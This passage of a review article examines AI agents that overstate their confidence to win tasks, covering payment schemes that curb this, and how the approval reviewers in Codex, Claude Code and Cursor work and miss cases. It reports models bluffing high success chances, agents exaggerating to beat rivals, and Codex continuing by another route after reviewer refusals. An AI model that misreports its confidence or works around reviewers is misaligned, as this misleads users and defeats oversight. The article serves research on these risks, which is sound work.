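Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, in the agent's role. They ran 4,000 trials with different levels of trust and patience. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so false reports couldn't be honest mistakes. The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, and a 15% chance on only about 2% of the easy ones.

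The prompt also included the line "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY," an instruction to maximise total payoff, and a statement that a strategic agent's report need not match its true chance of success. So the 56% measures the model's behaviour in an assigned role. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap between the model's knowledge and its reports to incentives, but these instructions explain it at least as well.

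The model was honest on the other 44% of hard tasks, even though the theory often favoured bluffing. This seems to have come more from underestimating how readily the user would accept its reports and forgive its failures than from reluctance to mislead. When the user was certain to accept a report of 85%, the model's average estimate of the chance of acceptance was 68%. It also behaved as if one failure could always destroy its reputation, even where the user would have forgiven it. In almost a third of trials, the payoffs it wrote down were equal for both reports. In the rest, it sent the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time. But the model wrote the payoffs and the report in the same response, which weakens this evidence because it could have fitted one to the other.

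The model bluffed on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks, depending on which of five versions of the prompt it was given. The lowest rate came from the version that required it to write down the expected payoff of each report before choosing one. Arghal and colleagues point out that a company could use prompt wording to make bluffing more or less frequent, through instructions that its users never see.

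### The same game with mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times. It stated its confidence in its own answers both when asked directly and when the question was part of the game.

| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Right answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
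| Difference between the two | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Right answers among reports of 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, mostly because accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points, while confidence rose by 3.5. Arghal and colleagues couldn't find out why accuracy fell. It was still lower when they shortened the prompt, raised the limit on response length, or removed the instruction to reason about the game. The long description of the game may have distracted the model.

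The loss of discrimination is clearer evidence that the incentive did harm. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 100%, and almost all the rest were round numbers such as 80% or 90%. When asked directly, the model used round numbers only 10% of the time. The reports in the game therefore lost distinctions that no later correction can restore.

In the game, the model reported at least 60% confidence in 65% of the cases where its direct confidence was below 60%. Some of those reports would probably have been at least 60% anyway, because unusually low first answers tend to rise when the question is repeated, as the Chicago doctors' did.

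### Why scepticism recovers so little

Suppose a user has 100 tasks, half of them easy for the agent, and the agent bluffs on 56% of the hard ones. An honest agent would get only the 50 easy tasks, and the user would gain 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. The bluffing agent also gets 28 hard tasks, and the user loses 0.45 on each, or 12.6 in total. A user who believes the agent's reports is therefore slightly worse off than with no agent.

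Suppose the user knows exactly how often the agent bluffs. The agent will complete about 60% of the 78 tasks it reports at 85%, which is just below the break-even point, so the user's best response is to do everything without it. That avoids the small loss but recovers none of the 12.5, because the user still can't tell the 50 easy tasks from the 28 hard ones.

Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for users facing various mixtures of honest and strategic agents, using the bluffing rates they had measured. A user who believes every report loses 68% of the gain that an always-honest agent would provide. A user who knows how often strategic agents bluff and responds as well as possible still suffers 71% of that loss. This share is 59% when a tenth of agents are honest and 95% when nine tenths are. Users who face mostly honest agents gain little from scepticism because they would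 usually delegate anyway.

The 68% figure depends on strong assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. They also applied the rate for an able agent to less able ones, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it had low ability. The reason scepticism recovers so little doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it holds whenever one number covers both good and bad cases.

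More capable agents reduce the harm because there are fewer hard tasks to bluff about. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off with agents than without them only if at least 64% of the agents are able. Even if all of them are able, the user loses 36% of the gain that honest agents would provide. A user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates the agents' ability rejects too many good ones, and does worse than a trusting user if more than 73% of agents are able.

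Users can do better by checking the work, because a check gives them new information about the particular task. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers should treat an AI system's stated uncertainty as a strategic signal that shapes, over time, when people accept its output and when they verify it. In their pilot study with 180 people, an interface designed this way made users check more and made them far less likely to accept wrong answers without checking. Checking takes time, so users who accept fewer errors aren't necessarily better off. Arghal and colleagues note that this framework keeps the rule for signalling uncertainty fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes its reports to win work.

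### Six agents competing for two places

Zhou and colleagues studied competing AI agents. For each of 200 web search queries, six agents each found some material and estimated the chance that it was relevant. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and a much larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers kept the material and first estimates fixed, then asked each agent for a final confidence report under different payment rules. The agents with the two highest reports won places.

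| Payment described to the agents | Average change in confidence | Agents outside the top two that reported enough to win a place |
|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | 0% |
| A prize for winning a place | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The prize and a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The baseline is useful because the second reports differed from the first by 0.185 on average even when no prize was involved. That difference makes the 0% in the first row hard to explain, unless the paper counted crossings from the second report instead of the first.

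The scoring rule removed about two thirds of the average increase, but half the agents that would have lost still claimed enough to win. The payoffs would have justified even more of them doing so. A place was worth 1, as was a perfect accuracy score, so even the largest possible exaggeration lowered the score by no more than 1. By the threshold inequality, exaggeration is then worthwhile whenever it wins a place. The agents may have miscalculated, or a mention of accuracy may have been enough to make them more careful. Miscalculation seems to be at least part of the reason, because when Zhou and colleagues gave agents a tool that calculated the payoffs under the same rule, the share of would-be losers that claimed enough to win rose to 75.3%.

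### Deductions, audits and a charge for displacing others

Zhou and colleagues tested two payment schemes designed to make honest reporting the best strategy. The simpler one, Boutilier's compensation, deducts the value of winning a place from each winner's payment, leaving only the accuracy score. The operator checks a random 30% of all the material and scales up the scores proportionally.

The other scheme adds a credit for winners whose material turns out to be relevant and a deduction for displacing other agents. Suppose there is one place and a rival reports 60%. An agent that wins the place has 0.60 deducted, the expected value of the rival's material. If the agent's private estimate for its own material is 70%, its expected credit is 0.70, so it gains 0.10 on average by winning. If its estimate is 55%, it would lose 0.05 on average, so it does better if the rival wins.

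The charge matters most near the cutoff. An agent that raises its report from 55% to 60% loses only 0.0025 under the Brier score, but it loses another 0.05 through the charge if it displaces the better rival. For small exaggerations, the loss from the charge is proportional to the gap between the agents, while the Brier penalty is proportional to the square of that gap.

In the next test, language models again chose the reports, this time with the payoff tool.

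| Payment | Average distance from first estimate | Agents outside the top two that reported enough to win | Same winners, in the same order, as the first estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Prize deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Prize deducted, with credit and displacement charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes almost eliminated the distortion, but the agents had a tool that gave them a table of the expected payoff for every report they were allowed to make. The tool calculated these payoffs by treating the agent's first estimate as the chance that its material was relevant. The honest report had the highest payoff under both schemes, so the agent only had to choose the row with the highest number. The tool didn't mark that row or submit a report, so the agents still made the choice, but the test mainly shows that they could read a table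 and were willing to follow it. Zhou and colleagues did not test either scheme without the tool, so we don't know whether describing the payments to the agents would be enough.

The simpler scheme did better on two of the three measures in the table. The evidence for the displacement charge comes from simulations in which a program chose the reports and the payoff calculations contained errors. With moderate errors, the winners changed in 18.6% of cases under the simpler scheme and 11.2% under the scheme with the charge.

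Both schemes require the operator to know what a place is worth to the agents. In another simulation, a 5% mistake about this value cut the share of queries with the correct winners from 100% to 46.5% with the displacement charge and to about 15% without it. By the threshold inequality, an agent that values a place at 0.05 more than the operator deducts can gain from overstating its confidence by up to 22 percentage points. In the example with one place, the displacement charge reduces this limit to about five points.

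A different problem with rare audits is that payments vary more. At an audit rate of 10%, they varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full auditing, and the operator checked none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds.

Better calibration doesn't remove the need for these schemes. In the simulations, DeepSeek's estimates were by far the best calibrated, but under the prize and Brier score its reports moved furthest from them, by 0.668 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. A program chose those reports, so the difference isn't evidence of DeepSeek's own tendency to exaggerate. It arises because an agent that correctly gives its material a low chance must raise its report further to reach a winning number.

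### Instructions and trained habits

Both experiments described the payoffs in the prompt and did not train the models on them. The Confidence Game prompt also explicitly told the model to maximise its payoff. Zhou and colleagues may have done the same, but their full prompts are in separate files and the paper doesn't make this clear. The results show that current models can exaggerate their confidence when told about a reward for it, but not that models have learned to do so whenever their stated confidence decides whether they are used. They are still a reasonable warning about agents whose instructions mention revenue, engagement or beating competitors.

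Selecting agents by confidence can work badly even without a prize. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied groups of agents in which the most confident one speaks next. In the main test, average stated confidence was 79% and accuracy was 52%, though confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. In two tests with Gemma models, choosing the most confident agent gave results 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing at random. The most confident agent is often the most overconfident, so these failures can happen even if no agent inflates its confidence in order to be chosen.

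Testing for a trained habit would require a different experiment, in which passing the gate is part of the training reward. No published study seems to have done this and then measured the model's confidence reports. The closest is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training increased sales, votes and engagement, but also misrepresentation, such as sales pitches with claims that contradicted the product descriptions. Audience approval was the training signal, much as passing a gate might be. But the models were not reporting probabilities, and no accuracy score discouraged misrepresentation.

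Training can also improve an agent's judgement about when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes a model rewarded for asking a human well-targeted questions when a task was missing necessary information. A separate part of the reward stopped it from learning never to ask. On new tasks, the trained model asked a larger share of the questions it needed to ask and fewer unnecessary ones. The improvement carried over between database queries and software engineering, so the model had apparently learned more than the habits of one kind of task. The paper points out that training for task completion or human preference doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

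To test for a trained habit, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for accurate confidence and the other also for passing an 80% gate. The developer would then ask both for confidence reports on new tasks, without mentioning a gate or a reward. If the second copy still reported higher confidence for equally good work, the habit would have come from training. Training a third copy with a 90% gate would show whether its reports clustered around the new threshold.

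### When an agent should ask a human

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyses an agent that uses its own estimated chance of being right to decide whether to act or ask. If asking costs a human *c* in time and a mistake costs *w*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*, where *p* is the chance that the agent is right. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *c*/*w*

If a mistake is five times as bad as asking, an agent should act without asking only when its chance of being right is at least 80%. An agent that overestimates every chance by ten points will act when its real chance is only 70%, where the expected harm from acting is 1.5 times the harm from asking.

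An agent decides whether to act or ask for help even if it never states a number, because every time it runs a command it has chosen not to ask first. The paper therefore also infers each model's threshold from its behaviour, as the accuracy at which it asks for help half the time. Developers can use this to check whether an agent's threshold suits the harm that mistakes and unnecessary questions would cause in their own application.

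### Approval in current coding agents

The main approval systems in three widely used coding tools use fixed rules for most actions and a separate model for the rest, rather than relying on this kind of self-assessment.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. It has to request approval for anything else. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve these requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the mode changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

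*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separated the main agent from the reviewer. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, which "creates pressure" to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

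A 99% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient. To find out which, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases it should refuse. It caught 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far trying to help, for instance by weakening security settings. They warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

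By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before every file change and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and tend to stop reading them carefully. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without approval. A separate model, called a classifier, reviews riskier actions such as shell commands and changes outside the project.

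The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't get a command approved with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". In tests, the classifier was worse at catching agents that exceeded what the user had authorized when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands.

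The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a human.

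Cursor, another coding tool, uses a similar system by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier that is more lenient when less is at stake and can open the files a command would use before deciding whether to allow it. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption. The developers also ran the same cases repeatedly, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. Repeating cases could be just as useful for testing confidence reports.

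In all three tools, the agent still chooses which actions to attempt, so its own judgement matters. Each refusal comes with an explanation, which helps the agent find a safer method but could teach it how to phrase the next request. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals. If a developer also used the reviewer's approvals as a training reward, the agent would have a direct incentive to learn what the reviewer accepts.

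These reviewers mainly judge whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, not whether the work is correct. In both Codex and Claude Code, an agent can write a faulty function inside its project folder and report that it works without the reviewer examining it.
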